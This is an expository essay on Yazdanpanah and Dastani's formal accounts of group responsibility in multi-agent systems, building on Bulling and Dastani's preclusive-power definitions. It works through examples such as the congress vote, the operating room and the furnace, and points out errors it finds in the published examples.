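# Yazdanpanah and Dastani's early formal models of group responsibility in multi-agent systems

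## Responsibility as the power to prevent an outcome

A multi-agent system consists of several agents, such as programs, robots, people, or political parties, whose separate choices together determine what happens. When something goes wrong in such a system, or might go wrong, one can ask which agents are responsible, individually or as a group. Vahid Yazdanpanah and Mehdi Dastani, computer scientists who worked together at Utrecht University, published two formal accounts of group responsibility in 2015 and 2016. In both, a group's responsibility for an outcome depends on its power to prevent that outcome. Both also assign numbers to groups that don't have enough power to prevent it.

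Yazdanpanah and Dastani gave their first account in *Quantified Degrees of Group Responsibility*, written for COIN, a workshop on coordination, organizations, institutions and norms held in Istanbul on 4 May 2015. A draft is in the workshop volume, Noriega and Sensoy (2015), *COIN@AAMAS2015 Pre-Proceedings*, and a revised version appeared in the final proceedings in 2016. Two shorter versions followed, *Quantified Group Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* for the 2016 WOA workshop and an extended abstract in 2018. Both refer readers to the COIN paper for the full treatment. The second account, Yazdanpanah and Dastani (2016), *Distant Group Responsibility in Multi-agent Systems*, is a separate paper from the PRIMA conference. By then Yazdanpanah, whose master's Dastani had supervised at Utrecht, had moved to the University of Twente for a doctorate.

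Dastani had already worked out the basic definitions with Nils Bulling of Clausthal University in their 2013 paper *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings*. The later papers make little sense without it.

### Enforcing and avoiding

Bulling and Dastani describe a system as a concurrent game structure, a model they take from Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman's work on temporal logic. The model is still a standard framework for logics of strategic reasoning, as Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026) note in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames*. It has five parts: a finite set of agents N, a set of states Q, a finite set of actions Act, a function d giving the actions available to each agent in each state, and a function o giving the next state once all agents have simultaneously chosen their actions. A state of affairs S is a set of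 states, usually an outcome somebody wants to prevent, and S̄ is the set of all other states.

Two robots roll toward each other down a corridor just wide enough for them to pass. In the starting state q₀, each can steer to the north or south wall. The system moves to the state "jam" if they pick the same wall and to "clear" if they pick different walls. In either of those states, the robots can only wait. Let S be {jam}.

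A group C has two kinds of power here, and they differ only in the order of the quantifiers:

- C can *enforce* S in state q if there is a joint action of C such that, for every joint action of the remaining agents, the next state is in S.
- C can *avoid* S in state q if, for every joint action of the remaining agents, there is a joint action of C such that the next state is in S̄.

Robot 1 alone can avoid the jam, because whichever wall robot 2 picks, robot 1 has a reply that keeps the corridor clear. But robot 1 cannot enforce S̄, because it must choose without seeing robot 2's choice, and either wall might be the wrong one. The two together can enforce S̄ by agreeing that one goes north and the other south. A group that can enforce S̄ can always avoid S, but the converse fails, as robot 1's case shows.

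Enforcing corresponds to what game theorists call α-effectivity. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, calls a coalition α-effective for a set of states if it can guarantee an outcome in that set. Avoiding corresponds to β-effectivity, which is a rather weak power because C can avoid S exactly when the agents outside C cannot enforce S. For example, robot 1 can avoid the jam merely because robot 2 cannot force one.

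Bulling and Dastani therefore base responsibility on enforcement. A group has *preclusive power* over S when it can enforce S̄, that is, when it can prevent S whatever everyone else does. The term comes from the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who distinguished affirmative and preclusive "faces" of power in his 1982 essay *Power in Game Forms*, reprinted in a journal in 1999.

It is easy to mistake the groups that can bring about an outcome for those that can prevent it, and Yazdanpanah and Dastani's 2015 workshop draft contains this mistake in its running example. A congress has five Democrats, three Republicans and two Greens, each party votes as a bloc, and a bill needs six votes to pass. The draft lists the Democrats with the Greens, and the Democrats with the Republicans, as the groups responsible for the bill's approval, but these are the smallest alliances that can pass it. Blocking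 the bill takes only five votes, so the Democrats can do it alone, and so can the Republicans and Greens together. The 2016 text gives the correct groups, and the draft's figures for this example are best discarded.

### Responsible and weakly responsible groups

Preclusive power by itself is too generous a test. If a group can prevent S, so can the same group plus any number of bystanders, up to the set of all agents. Bulling and Dastani remove the bystanders in two ways:

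- C is *responsible* for S in state q if C can enforce S̄ and every group that can enforce S̄ contains C.
- C is *weakly responsible* for S in state q if C can enforce S̄ and no proper subgroup of C can.

At most one group can be responsible, since any two would have to contain each other and so be the same group, though many groups may be weakly responsible. Both notions depend on the state, so a group can be responsible for a jam at one moment and not at the next. In the corridor, the pair of robots is the responsible group, so it is also the only weakly responsible one.

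An anonymous reviewer supplied an example that shows the difference between weak responsibility and responsibility in the strict sense. Two drivers can each drive or wait, and if both drive, they crash. A third agent, a relative of Driver 2, can wait or can poison Driver 2, who is then unable to drive. Each of the three can prevent the crash alone, the drivers by waiting and the relative by poisoning Driver 2. So {1}, {2} and {3} are all weakly responsible for the crash. A responsible group would have to be a subset of all three. Only the empty group is, and it cannot prevent the crash. Hence no group is responsible in the strict sense, although Bulling and Dastani add that in ordinary speech there are three responsible parties.

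Bulling and Dastani also accept that, under their notion of responsibility, the relative who refrained from poisoning anyone is exactly as responsible for the crash as the two drivers. They remark that poisoning should not be a serious alternative, but their notion gives them no way to represent this. The only way to get the ordinary verdict is to remove "poison" from the relative's available actions, which builds the moral judgement into the model before anyone computes responsibility.

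### Which members matter most

Some members of a weakly responsible group may be easier to replace than others. Bulling and Dastani capture this with two properties that a subgroup can have when it is removed from a weakly responsible group C and replacements can be drawn from all the agents, including those removed. The subgroup is *crucial* in C if every set of replacements that makes the group weakly responsible again must include the whole subgroup. It is *necessary* in C, which is a stronger condition, if every set of replacements that restores preclusive power must include the whole subgroup, even when the resulting group may have redundant members.

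Bulling and Dastani give an example with four agents, each choosing action 1 or action 2. The outcome to prevent is q₁. The system goes to q₂ instead if agents 1, 2 and 3 all choose action 1, or if agents 2 and 4 both choose action 2. They list {1, 2, 3} and {2, 4} as the weakly responsible groups and conclude that agent 2, who belongs to both, is the most responsible.

The published list of weakly responsible groups is incomplete because it omits {1, 3, 4}. If agents 1 and 3 choose action 1 and agent 4 chooses action 2, the first condition holds when agent 2 picks action 1, and the second holds when agent 2 picks action 2. So {1, 3, 4} can prevent q₁ without agent 2, and no two of its members can do it alone. There are then three weakly responsible groups, and no agent belongs to all three, so agent 2 loses its special place. The error doesn't affect the theory, and giving agent 2 a third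 action that satisfies neither condition would fix the example. Every group with preclusive power would then need agent 2, and the published list would be correct.

In the corrected example, agent 1 is crucial in {1, 2, 3} but not necessary. Replacing agent 1 with agent 4 gives {2, 3, 4}, which can prevent q₁, so agent 1 is not necessary. But agent 3 is now superfluous, so {2, 3, 4} is not weakly responsible, and only reinstating agent 1 restores a weakly responsible group. Agent 3 is crucial for the same reason. Yet the pair {1, 3} is not crucial, because agent 4 can replace both. Whether an agent is crucial thus depends a good deal on who else stays in the group, which makes cruciality an uncertain guide to any one member's importance.

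The union of two necessary subgroups of a weakly responsible group is also necessary, so each such group has a largest necessary subgroup. Bulling and Dastani prove that this subgroup is the same in every weakly responsible group. They call it the *most responsible coalition*, and their main theorem is that it equals the intersection of all weakly responsible groups.

If a subgroup is necessary in C, every other weakly responsible group D must contain it, because using D as the replacements restores preclusive power. Every necessary subgroup therefore lies in the intersection of all weakly responsible groups. Conversely, if we remove this intersection from C and add replacements that restore preclusive power, the new group contains some minimal group with that power. This minimal group contains the intersection by definition. Since the intersection's members are gone from C, they must be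 among the replacements.

So the most responsible coalition consists of the agents without whom no coalition can prevent S. In the corrected example, that is agent 2. In the drivers example, it is empty because no agent is indispensable.

### Power without blame

These definitions concern only ability. Bulling and Dastani show this formally by rewriting them in a logic whose only special elements are an operator for what a group can ensure and quantifiers over groups. They deliberately leave out moral standing, intention and any causal link between the group and the outcome. A group need not be able to bring about an outcome to be responsible for it. In the congress example, the Greens and Republicans together can block the bill and so are weakly responsible for its approval, although their five votes could not pass it.

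The 2013 paper adds a way to test whether a group used its power. An observer collects evidence of the form "agent i took action a in state q", deletes from the model every transition that contradicts it, and tests the group again. If a weakly responsible group is no longer weakly responsible in the reduced model, the observer may hold it responsible under the evidence. For example, if the evidence is that Driver 1 drove, {1} can no longer prevent the crash in the reduced model, and the observer may say that Driver 1 acted incautiously, whether or not a crash followed.

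Suppose the evidence is that Driver 1 waited. No crash can occur in the reduced model, so even the empty group counts as preventing one, and {1} is no longer minimal. The definition therefore lets an observer hold Driver 1 responsible for a crash on the evidence of having waited. It also lets the observer hold Driver 2 responsible, with no evidence about Driver 2, which contradicts the paper's proposition that evidence against a group must concern at least one of its members. This happens because a group can stop being weakly responsible either by losing its power or by becoming larger than it needs to be. Testing only for lost power would repair the definition.

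### Looking forward and looking back

Writers on responsibility commonly distinguish between backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility. Backward-looking responsibility concerns something that has already happened. In Bulling and Dastani's example, the staff of a university department may be collectively responsible for its poor teaching. Forward-looking responsibility concerns what is still to come, as when a researcher is obliged to ensure that the results are truthful.

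Bulling and Dastani classify their notion as neither forward-looking nor backward-looking, because the power to prevent S does not imply a duty to prevent it, and S need not have happened. Yazdanpanah and Dastani adopt the same definitions but call the approach forward-looking. They use the label for agents' capacities with regard to an outcome, whereas the earlier paper tied it to obligation. Both senses appear in the abstract of a later talk, Yazdanpanah and Dastani's *Formal Methods for Responsibility Reasoning in Multiagent Systems* (2021), where forward-looking responsibility is about who "can/should" ensure something. A concurrent game structure determines who can ensure an outcome, but determining who should requires a separate body of norms. It seems safest to read "forward-looking" in the 2015 and 2016 papers as referring to capacity.

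Blaming a group after the fact would require more than showing that it could have prevented the outcome, because its members may not have known that they could. Later work addresses this problem. If an observer knows only that S has occurred, Bulling and Dastani recommend a cautious rule, which calls a group responsible only if it was responsible in every state from which S was one step away.

Under the older definitions, a group without preclusive power is not responsible at all, however close it comes to having that power. Robot 1 needs only robot 2's cooperation to rule out a jam, yet it is no more responsible than the empty group. Crucial and necessary subgroups do not help much, since they classify parts of a group that already has the power and yield no numbers. In 2015, Yazdanpanah and Dastani set out to solve this problem by giving every group a degree of responsibility, even if the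 degree is zero. They propose two such degrees, one structural and one functional. Their motivating case is a campaigner with limited money who wants the bill stopped. Neither the three Republicans nor the two Greens can block it alone, but the Republicans would supply more of the five votes needed, so the campaigner has reason to spend more on them.

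## Structural and functional degrees of responsibility

The structural degree puts a number on the campaigner's reasoning. To find it for a group C, Yazdanpanah and Dastani compare C with each weakly responsible group Ĉ, that is, with each minimal group that can prevent S. They count the members of Ĉ that C lacks, divide by the size of Ĉ and subtract the result from 1, which leaves the fraction of Ĉ that C supplies. The structural degree of C is the largest of these fractions:

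SDR(C) = max (1 − |Ĉ \ C| / |Ĉ|), over all weakly responsible groups Ĉ in the current state.

Members of C outside Ĉ don't affect the fraction. A group that contains every member of some weakly responsible group gets 1, and a group that shares no members with any weakly responsible group gets 0. In the corridor, where only the pair of robots can rule out a jam, each robot now gets 1/2 and the empty group gets 0.

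The degree is undefined when no group can prevent S. This happens only if every combination of actions leads into S, because otherwise all the agents together could choose one that doesn't.

### The congress

Yazdanpanah and Dastani treat two groups in the ten-member congress as weakly responsible for the bill's approval: the five Democrats, and the two Greens together with the three Republicans. The Greens are two of the second group's five members, so their degree of responsibility is 2/5. The Republicans' degree is 3/5. The Democrats have a degree of 1, as do the Greens and Republicans together.

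These degrees do not follow from Yazdanpanah and Dastani's published model. The model has ten agents, each free to vote yes or no, so the transition function has to encode the assumption that parties vote as blocs. It does this by returning the system to the starting state if members of a party vote differently. But the bill has not passed in the starting state, so that state is outside S, and splitting a party's vote prevents approval.

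A lone Democrat can now stop the bill by voting no, because either the other Democrats also vote no and the bill fails, or the party splits. The two Greens can stop it by voting differently from each other, as can any two Republicans. A Green and a Republican can stop it by both voting no, since either one of their parties splits or both parties oppose the bill. A lone Green or Republican can't, because the rest of the party may vote the same way while the other two parties vote yes.

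By these definitions, fifteen groups are weakly responsible: each of the five Democrats alone, and each of the ten pairs formed from the other five members. The Greens as a group and the Republicans as a group each have degree 1, and a single Green has degree 1/2. Repeating the vote doesn't help, since a Democrat who votes no every time can block the bill forever.

Yazdanpanah and Dastani use the same rule in the WOA version. Their definition requires the transition function to be defined for either all combinations of actions in a state or none of them, so split votes had to lead to some state.

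The simplest fix is to let all ten members vote independently. Any five can then block the bill, because at most five yes votes remain, but no four can. This reproduces the published degrees, but they no longer depend on party membership. The Greens get 2/5 because there are two of them, and any two Democrats would get the same.

Treating each party as a single agent with a weighted vote would instead keep the blocs. Yazdanpanah and Dastani acknowledge that their assumption amounts to this, and say they keep the party setting because it is realistic and makes the weights more intuitive. With three agents, however, the Greens and the Republicans each make up half of a two-member group, so both get 1/2.

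| Model | Weakly responsible groups | Greens | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed, split votes return to the start | Each single Democrat; any two other members | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten independent voters | Any five members | 2/5 | 3/5 | 1 |
| Three parties as single agents | Democrats; Greens with Republicans | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The last row weakens the campaigner's reason for spending more on the Republicans, because if parties vote as blocs, neither small party is of any use without the other. The degrees in this model also depend on how the other votes are divided among parties. Yazdanpanah and Dastani mention that two Republicans could secede and form a Tea Party. Blocking the bill without the Democrats would then take three parties, and the Greens' degree would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 although they would still have two votes out of ten.

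Measures of responsibility based on causation are sensitive to the same modelling choice. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) discusses two voters who control blocs of eight and three votes. The smaller voter's degree of responsibility depends on whether the larger one may split its vote. Halpern counts this dependence on the model as an advantage, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model better describes the world. That seems right, but only if the degrees are derived from the model as stated.

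### The operating room

The second example does not have this problem. A surgeon, an assistant and an anaesthetist can each perform their role or refuse. The patient dies if the anaesthetist refuses, or if the surgeon and the assistant both refuse. The patient ends up in medium health if only the assistant refuses, and in infirm health if only the surgeon refuses. Here S is the patient's death.

The surgeon and the anaesthetist form one weakly responsible group, and the assistant and the anaesthetist form the other. Each of the three people is half of at least one of these pairs, so each has a structural degree of 1/2. The surgeon and the assistant together also have a degree of only 1/2, because they are substitutes for each other and neither pair contains both. Any group with the anaesthetist and at least one of the others has a degree of 1.

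It is odd that the anaesthetist has the same structural degree as the surgeon and the assistant. Nobody can guarantee the patient's survival without the anaesthetist, whereas the surgeon and the assistant can each replace the other. In the older theory, the anaesthetist alone is the most responsible coalition, as Bulling and Dastani define it, because only the anaesthetist belongs to both pairs. The structural degree does not reflect this difference because it depends only on each group's best case, which for the surgeon and the anaesthetist alike is to be half of a pair.

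### General properties of the structural degree

A group has a structural degree of 1 exactly when it contains a weakly responsible group, that is, when it can prevent S. A group with a lower degree needs help from other agents to prevent S.

Adding members to a group never lowers its degree, since the larger group lacks no more members of any Ĉ than before. Yazdanpanah and Dastani call this monotonicity, and point out that a group with a higher degree doesn't necessarily contain every group with a lower one. For example, the surgeon and anaesthetist together have a degree of 1 and the assistant has a degree of 1/2, but the assistant isn't in their group.

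Yazdanpanah and Dastani call an agent a dictator if that agent alone forms the unique responsible group. An agent is a dictator exactly when every group containing it has degree 1 and every other group has degree 0. Degrees can also be limited to 0 and 1 when there is no dictator. In the drivers example, each of the three agents can prevent the crash alone, so every non-empty group has degree 1.

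A group's degree is the sum of its members' degrees if there is a unique responsible group Ĉ and it isn't empty, because every group's degree is then the fraction of Ĉ that it contains. In the corridor, for example, each of the two robots has degree 1/2, and together they have degree 1. Without such a Ĉ, the sum can differ from the group's degree. In the operating room, the three individual degrees add up to 3/2, although the whole team's degree is 1.

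Yazdanpanah and Dastani prove that having a unique weakly responsible group is sufficient for additivity. They don't prove that it is also necessary when S is possible, but this follows from their definitions. If degrees always add up and Ĉ is a weakly responsible group with n members, each member has a degree of at least 1/n and the n degrees must add up to 1, so each is exactly 1/n. Since the set of all agents also has degree 1, every agent outside Ĉ has degree 0. But a second weakly responsible group would have at least one member outside Ĉ with a degree above 0, so no second group can exist. Therefore, in any situation where agents can stand in for one another, one can't read the structural degrees of individuals as shares of a fixed total.

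If no combination of actions leads into S, even the empty group "prevents" S, so it is the unique responsible group. Yazdanpanah and Dastani give full degree to any group that contains a responsible group, and every group contains the empty group, so every group gets a degree of 1. (The formula itself gives zero divided by zero here.) They call this the responsibility paradox and conclude that the structural degree does not apply in such cases, because a degree of 1 no longer indicates any power that a campaigner could pay for.

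### Why the maximum?

Yazdanpanah and Dastani take the largest share because they are looking ahead to the most a group could contribute to preventing S. They believe that judgments of culpability after the event should instead consider the group's minimum preclusive power.

They don't define this minimum, but the obvious definition is an individual's smallest share across the weakly responsible groups. In the operating room, the surgeon and the assistant then drop to 0, because each is absent from one of the pairs, while the anaesthetist stays at 1/2. In general, an individual's smallest share is above zero exactly when they belong to the most responsible coalition. The minimum therefore distinguishes the indispensable agents from the rest, which the maximum can't do. A campaigner would want to know who they are too, since money spent on the surgeon and the assistant achieves nothing if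 the anaesthetist refuses.

A further objection to relying on the best case is that it ignores how many weakly responsible groups an agent belongs to. For a single agent, the structural degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such group that contains the agent. An agent in one group of three would therefore get 1/3, while an agent in hundreds of groups of four would get only 1/4. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, make this objection to measures of the same form, which other researchers have used to assign responsibility to the states of a system. Baier and colleagues prefer the Shapley value, which takes every group into account.

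Political scientists had been measuring voters' power in related ways for decades. The two best-known measures are the Banzhaf index and the Shapley-Shubik index. As *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* explains, the Banzhaf index depends on the number of ways a voter can swing the outcome, and the Shapley-Shubik index depends on the number of orders of support in which the voter is pivotal. In an order of support, voters join a coalition one at a time, and the pivotal voter is the one who makes it win.

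Yazdanpanah and Dastani give several reasons why their degrees are different:

- The indices measure individuals, whereas the degrees apply to groups.
- The Banzhaf measure is about the probability of being the swing voter, whereas the structural degree is about a group's largest contribution.
- The Shapley-Shubik index depends on the order in which agents join, which they think belongs to the study of how coalitions form. Their degrees apply before any coalition has formed.
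- Winning groups in both indices can determine the outcome, whereas their own groups need only be able to prevent it.

The last difference matters less than it may seem, because counting a group as winning if it can block leaves each voter's value on either index unchanged.

The operating room example shows how much the choice of measure matters. The anaesthetist turns failure into success by joining the surgeon, the assistant or both, which makes three swings. The surgeon and the assistant each have one swing, when joining the anaesthetist alone. The Banzhaf index therefore gives the anaesthetist three times the score of each colleague, and the Shapley-Shubik index gives four times the score, while the structural degree is the same for all three.

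The three parties, treated as single agents, get these same ratios, with the Democrats corresponding to the anaesthetist. But the Democrats' structural degree for the bill's approval is 1, twice that of either small party. The Democrats can block the bill alone, while the anaesthetist can't save the patient alone but is irreplaceable. Both indices give these two kinds of power equal weight, whereas the structural degree counts only the power to act alone. That is defensible in a measure of how close a group is to being able to prevent something, but it makes the degree a poor measure of how much anyone's participation matters.

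### The functional degree

A group may also lack the power to prevent S now but gain it later. Yazdanpanah and Dastani measure this by the shortest sequence of joint actions, by all the agents, that takes the system from the current state to one where C is weakly responsible. If that sequence has l transitions, the functional degree of C is 1/(l + 1). A group that is already weakly responsible gets 1, and a group that is one transition away gets 1/2. If there is no such sequence, the degree is 0.

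The formula follows Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, which defines a past action's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would have made the outcome depend on that action. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6, because five other voters would have to switch before that voter's vote could decide the result. In a 6–5 victory, each of the six voters who backed the winner has a degree of 1. Yazdanpanah and Dastani count steps into the future instead of changes to what happened.

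Their example adds a president to the congress. Congress first votes on whether to authorise a war, and if at least six members approve, the president decides whether to start it. According to Yazdanpanah and Dastani, the Democrats have a functional degree of 1 at the start, as do the Greens and Republicans together, since either group can refuse authorisation. The president plays no part in the vote, but would be the only agent able to prevent the war after an approval. Because the approval is one transition away, the president's functional degree at the start is 1/2. They argue that it is therefore reasonable for an anti-war campaign to invest in the president before Congress has voted.

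A structural degree strictly between 0 and 1 implies that some other group can prevent the outcome now, while a functional degree in that range implies that the same group could prevent it in some other state. The functional degree rises at every step along a shortest path to power, and Yazdanpanah and Dastani prove that it does so only along a shortest path.

Yazdanpanah and Dastani acknowledge that that path need not correspond to any strategy of the group's own, so the group may have no control over whether the system takes it. Only Congress can let the president decide, and the president can only wait during the vote. The president's degree is 1/2 whether Congress is almost certain to approve the war or almost certain to refuse. Yazdanpanah and Dastani planned a version with probabilities, which might distinguish the two cases. The definition also does not require the path to stay outside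 S, so a group could have a positive degree because of a power it acquires only after the outcome has occurred.

A second weakness comes from requiring the group to be minimal. The surgeon and the anaesthetist can prevent the patient's death, and both are needed, so their functional degree is 1. If the assistant joins them, the functional degree falls to 0. The three can still prevent the death, but one of them is redundant, and there is no later state in which all three are needed. The structural degree is 1 for both groups. Similarly, the president's functional degree is 1/2, but the president and the Greens together get 0. Yazdanpanah and Dastani report these zeros as consequences of minimality. The zeros would mislead a campaigner, since a group that includes the president can do everything the president can do alone.

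A simple fix would be to count the transitions to a state in which the group can prevent S, whether or not the group is minimal. Adding members could then never lower the functional degree. Groups with redundant members would get credit, but the structural degree already gives them credit.

The war example also has a problem in the printed model. In the definitions that Yazdanpanah and Dastani take from 2013, preventing an outcome means keeping it from occurring at the next transition. War is two transitions away from the start, so no vote in Congress can lead to it immediately. Even the empty group therefore counts as preventing war at the start, which is the responsibility paradox again. The empty group is the only minimal one and gets a functional degree of 1. The Democrats get 0, as do the Greens and Republicans together, because neither group is weakly responsible for the war in any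 state. The president still gets 1/2, because the president is the only minimal group with the power to prevent war once Congress has approved it.

One can restore the published degrees by letting the members vote independently and including in S the states where Congress has approved the war. But this changes the outcome from war to either authorisation or war. It also leaves the president's degree at 1/2, which is too low if the aim is to prevent the war itself. The president can guarantee from the start that there will be no war by resolving to refuse whenever Congress approves. The president seems to lack this power at the start only because prevention is defined over a single transition.

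## Distant responsibility: preventing an outcome in several steps

Both of the 2015 degrees depend on whether a group can keep the state out of S in one transition. Yazdanpanah and Dastani let groups plan over several transitions in their second account, which they presented in Phuket in August 2016. In that account, a group is responsible for an outcome if its members have a joint strategy that avoids it in a certain number of steps. They point out that people often hold a political party responsible for a bill that it could have stopped through a series of moves.

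Their running example is an industrial furnace with three workers. At each step, every worker brings one unit of fuel, strikes a spark or rests. The furnace holds up to three units, and a spark lights it only if it is full when the step begins. Once it is lit, at least two workers must bring fuel at every step, or it burns up all its fuel and goes out. The outcome to prevent is inactivity, so S consists of the four states in which the furnace is unlit and holds zero to three units. The furnace starts empty.

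The 2015 degrees are not much help to a manager who wants this furnace lit. The structural degree is undefined, because no group can light an empty furnace in one step. The functional degree is 1/2 for a single worker, 1/3 for a pair and 0 for all three together. The furnace could be full after one transition, and any one worker could then light it. It could be lit after two transitions, and any two workers could then keep it burning for another step. The next step never requires all three. For a manager in a hurry, this ranking is backwards, since three workers can light the furnace sooner than two, and two sooner than one.

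### Strategies and distances

A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each state has a transition to the next. The current state is at position 0, and the state after d transitions is at position d. A memoryless strategy specifies an agent's action in each state, regardless of how the system got there. A collective strategy for a group contains one such strategy for each member. Its outcome is the set of all paths that can occur if the members follow it and the other agents act freely. Yazdanpanah and Dastani assume that all agents know the whole system.

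They define two abilities, here applied to S̄, the set of states outside S:

- C can *achieve* S̄ in d steps if it has a collective strategy that puts every resulting path in S̄ at step d, and it can't do this for any smaller number of steps.
- C can *maintain* S̄ in d steps if it has a collective strategy that puts every resulting path in S̄ at step d and at all later steps, and it can't do this from any earlier step on.

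A group is *distantly responsible* for S in d steps if it is a minimal group that can achieve S̄ in d steps. It is *strictly responsible* for S in d steps if it is a minimal group that can maintain S̄ in d steps.

When d is 1, only the joint action that a strategy prescribes in the current state matters, so achieving S̄ is the same as enforcing it. Distant responsibility in one step is therefore the weak responsibility that Bulling and Dastani defined in 2013.

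A group can be distantly responsible at no more than one distance, because only the smallest number of steps it needs to prevent the outcome counts. Adding members can reduce that number but can't increase it, since the original members can keep following their old strategy whatever the new ones do.

Yazdanpanah and Dastani adapt the structural degree to give degrees to the remaining groups. A group's degree at distance d is the largest fraction it supplies of the members of any group that is distantly responsible in d steps. At distance 1, this equals the structural degree. They calculate the strict degree in the same way from the strictly responsible groups.

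### Lighting the furnace

Three workers can light the empty furnace in two steps, by each bringing a unit of fuel and then striking a spark. A pair needs three steps, because they can bring only two units at first and must add a third before striking the spark. A lone worker needs four steps, three for the fuel and one for the spark. These are the times each group can guarantee without help. According to Yazdanpanah and Dastani, the responsible groups are therefore all three workers at distance 2, each pair at distance 3 and each single worker at distance 4. The degrees follow:

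| Group | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two workers | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| All three workers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A manager who needs the furnace lit in two steps can see from the first column that two workers are closer than one to being able to light it, although neither group can do it without help. With four steps, any one worker can light it alone.

The furnace goes out unless two workers bring fuel. The strict degrees match those in the table at distances 2 and 3 but are undefined at distance 4. A lone worker can light the furnace but can't keep it lit if the others rest. Yazdanpanah and Dastani suggest that a manager who wants continuous operation should invest more in groups that can maintain it than in groups that can only start it.

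### At step d or by step d?

The published result for a lone worker doesn't follow from the published definition. To achieve S̄ in four steps, the worker must guarantee that the furnace is burning at step 4 on every path, but the other two can prevent this by helping to light it too early. If all three workers bring fuel at the first step, the furnace is full at once. One of the others can then strike a spark, so the furnace is burning at step 2. If both then rest, it goes out and is empty at step 3. It can't be burning again at step 4, because an empty furnace takes at least two steps to light.

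The worker can't avoid this by refusing to strike the spark, since anyone can strike it. The worker also can't guarantee that the furnace will be lit at any other given step. The others can leave all the work to that worker, so the furnace is still unlit at steps 1 to 3, or they can first repeat the three-step cycle of filling, lighting and neglect as often as needed. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes no single worker responsible at any distance and leaves the degrees at distance 4 undefined for every group.

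The pairs don't have this problem. If the third worker helps and the furnace is lit at step 2, the pair can keep it lit at step 3. All three workers together control the timing completely.

The published result holds if the group need only guarantee that the path reaches S̄ *by* step d, even if it doesn't stay there. If a lone worker keeps bringing fuel until the furnace is full and then strikes a spark, the furnace will have been lit by step 4, whatever the others do. Yazdanpanah and Dastani seem to have meant this, since they describe single workers as able to end the inactivity but not to maintain the result.

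The change makes memoryless strategies less restrictive too. To be in S̄ at exactly step d, a group might have to wait on one visit to a state and act on another, depending on how quickly it got there. A memoryless strategy can't do that. If arriving early is good enough, the group can take the fastest guaranteed route from each state.

Distance 5 raises another difficulty because no group's smallest number of steps is five, so no group is responsible in five steps and every degree is undefined. A manager with five steps available would get no guidance, although any worker could do the job with a step left over. It would be better to drop the requirement that d be the smallest number of steps and to compare each group with the minimal groups that can reach S̄ by step d. In the furnace example, this keeps the same degrees at distances 2, 3 and 4 and applies those at distance 4 to every longer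 deadline.

Even with this repair, a longer deadline can lower an agent's degree. Suppose two firefighters together can put out a fire in one step, the first can put it out alone in two, and the second can't put it out alone at all. The second firefighter's degree is 1/2 for a deadline of one step and 0 for a deadline of two, because the first then has time to put out the fire alone. That is reasonable for a manager deciding whom to hire, but it means the degree doesn't measure how useful an agent is in general.

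### Strict responsibility without distant responsibility

Yazdanpanah and Dastani say that a strictly responsible group need not be distantly responsible. A group that can maintain S̄ from step d on can also achieve it in d steps or fewer, but a smaller group may be able to achieve S̄ without being able to maintain it. The larger group is then minimal for maintaining S̄ but not for achieving it.

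Yazdanpanah and Dastani are right, but their counterexample fails. They change the goal so that S̄ contains only the lit state and the unlit state with exactly two units of fuel. Together, the three workers can reach two units in one step, if two bring fuel and the third doesn't, and can then leave the furnace alone forever. So the three are strictly responsible in one step. Yazdanpanah and Dastani say that the three are not distantly responsible in one step because each pair can reach two units without the third worker.

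But no pair can guarantee exactly two units. If both members bring fuel, the third worker may also bring a unit, making three. If only one of them does, the third may rest, leaving one. If neither does, there can't be more than one unit. So the three workers are also the minimal group for achieving S̄ in one step, and they are strictly as well as distantly responsible.

A pump with two operators is a simpler counterexample that works. The pump is initially off, and S is the state of affairs in which it is off. Operator 1 can start it alone by pressing a pedal, but it keeps running only if both operators press their pedals at every step. Operator 1 can therefore get the pump running in one step but can't keep it running, since Operator 2 may stop pressing. Operator 2 can do neither, because Operator 1 may never press. Together they can keep the pump running from the first step on.

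The two operators are therefore strictly responsible in one step. They are not distantly responsible in one step, because Operator 1 alone would be enough, and they can't be distantly responsible in more steps, because they need only one.

### Outcomes that depend on nobody

Yazdanpanah and Dastani restrict their account to outcomes that depend on what the agents do. They call S *contingent* in d steps if all the agents together can achieve S̄ in at most d steps and the empty group can't.

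The condition about all the agents excludes outcomes that nobody can avoid in time. For example, an empty furnace will be inactive at the next step whatever the agents do, so its inactivity is not contingent in one step. The condition about the empty group excludes outcomes that can't happen, such as the same furnace being lit at the next step. This removes the cases that led to the responsibility paradox in 2015, in which every group got full credit for preventing something impossible.

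For any outcome that is contingent in d steps, at least one non-empty group is distantly responsible in d steps or fewer. One can find such a group by starting with all the agents and the smallest number of steps in which they can achieve S̄, then removing members for as long as the rest can still achieve it in that number of steps. The remaining group is minimal, and it can't be empty because the empty group can't achieve S̄ in time. Yazdanpanah and Dastani conclude that if a contingent outcome occurs, some group must have allowed it.

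The contingency condition is too strict for outcomes more than one step ahead. In the 2015 war example, even the empty group achieves peace in one step, because war can't break out that soon. War is therefore not contingent at any distance, and only the empty group, not the president, is distantly responsible for it.

This happens because achieving S̄ means being outside S at one moment. That suits the furnace, where S is already the case and has to be ended, but not a war or a patient's death, where S has to be kept from ever happening. It also means that a group can be distantly responsible in three steps because it has a strategy that allows S at step 1 and ends it at step 3.

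Strict responsibility handles the war correctly. The president can maintain peace from the first step on by resolving to refuse, while the empty group can't maintain it. So the president is strictly responsible in one step, with a degree of 1 instead of the functional degree of 1/2. The contingency condition would have to depend on whether the agents can maintain S̄, rather than merely achieve it, or it would still rule the war out.

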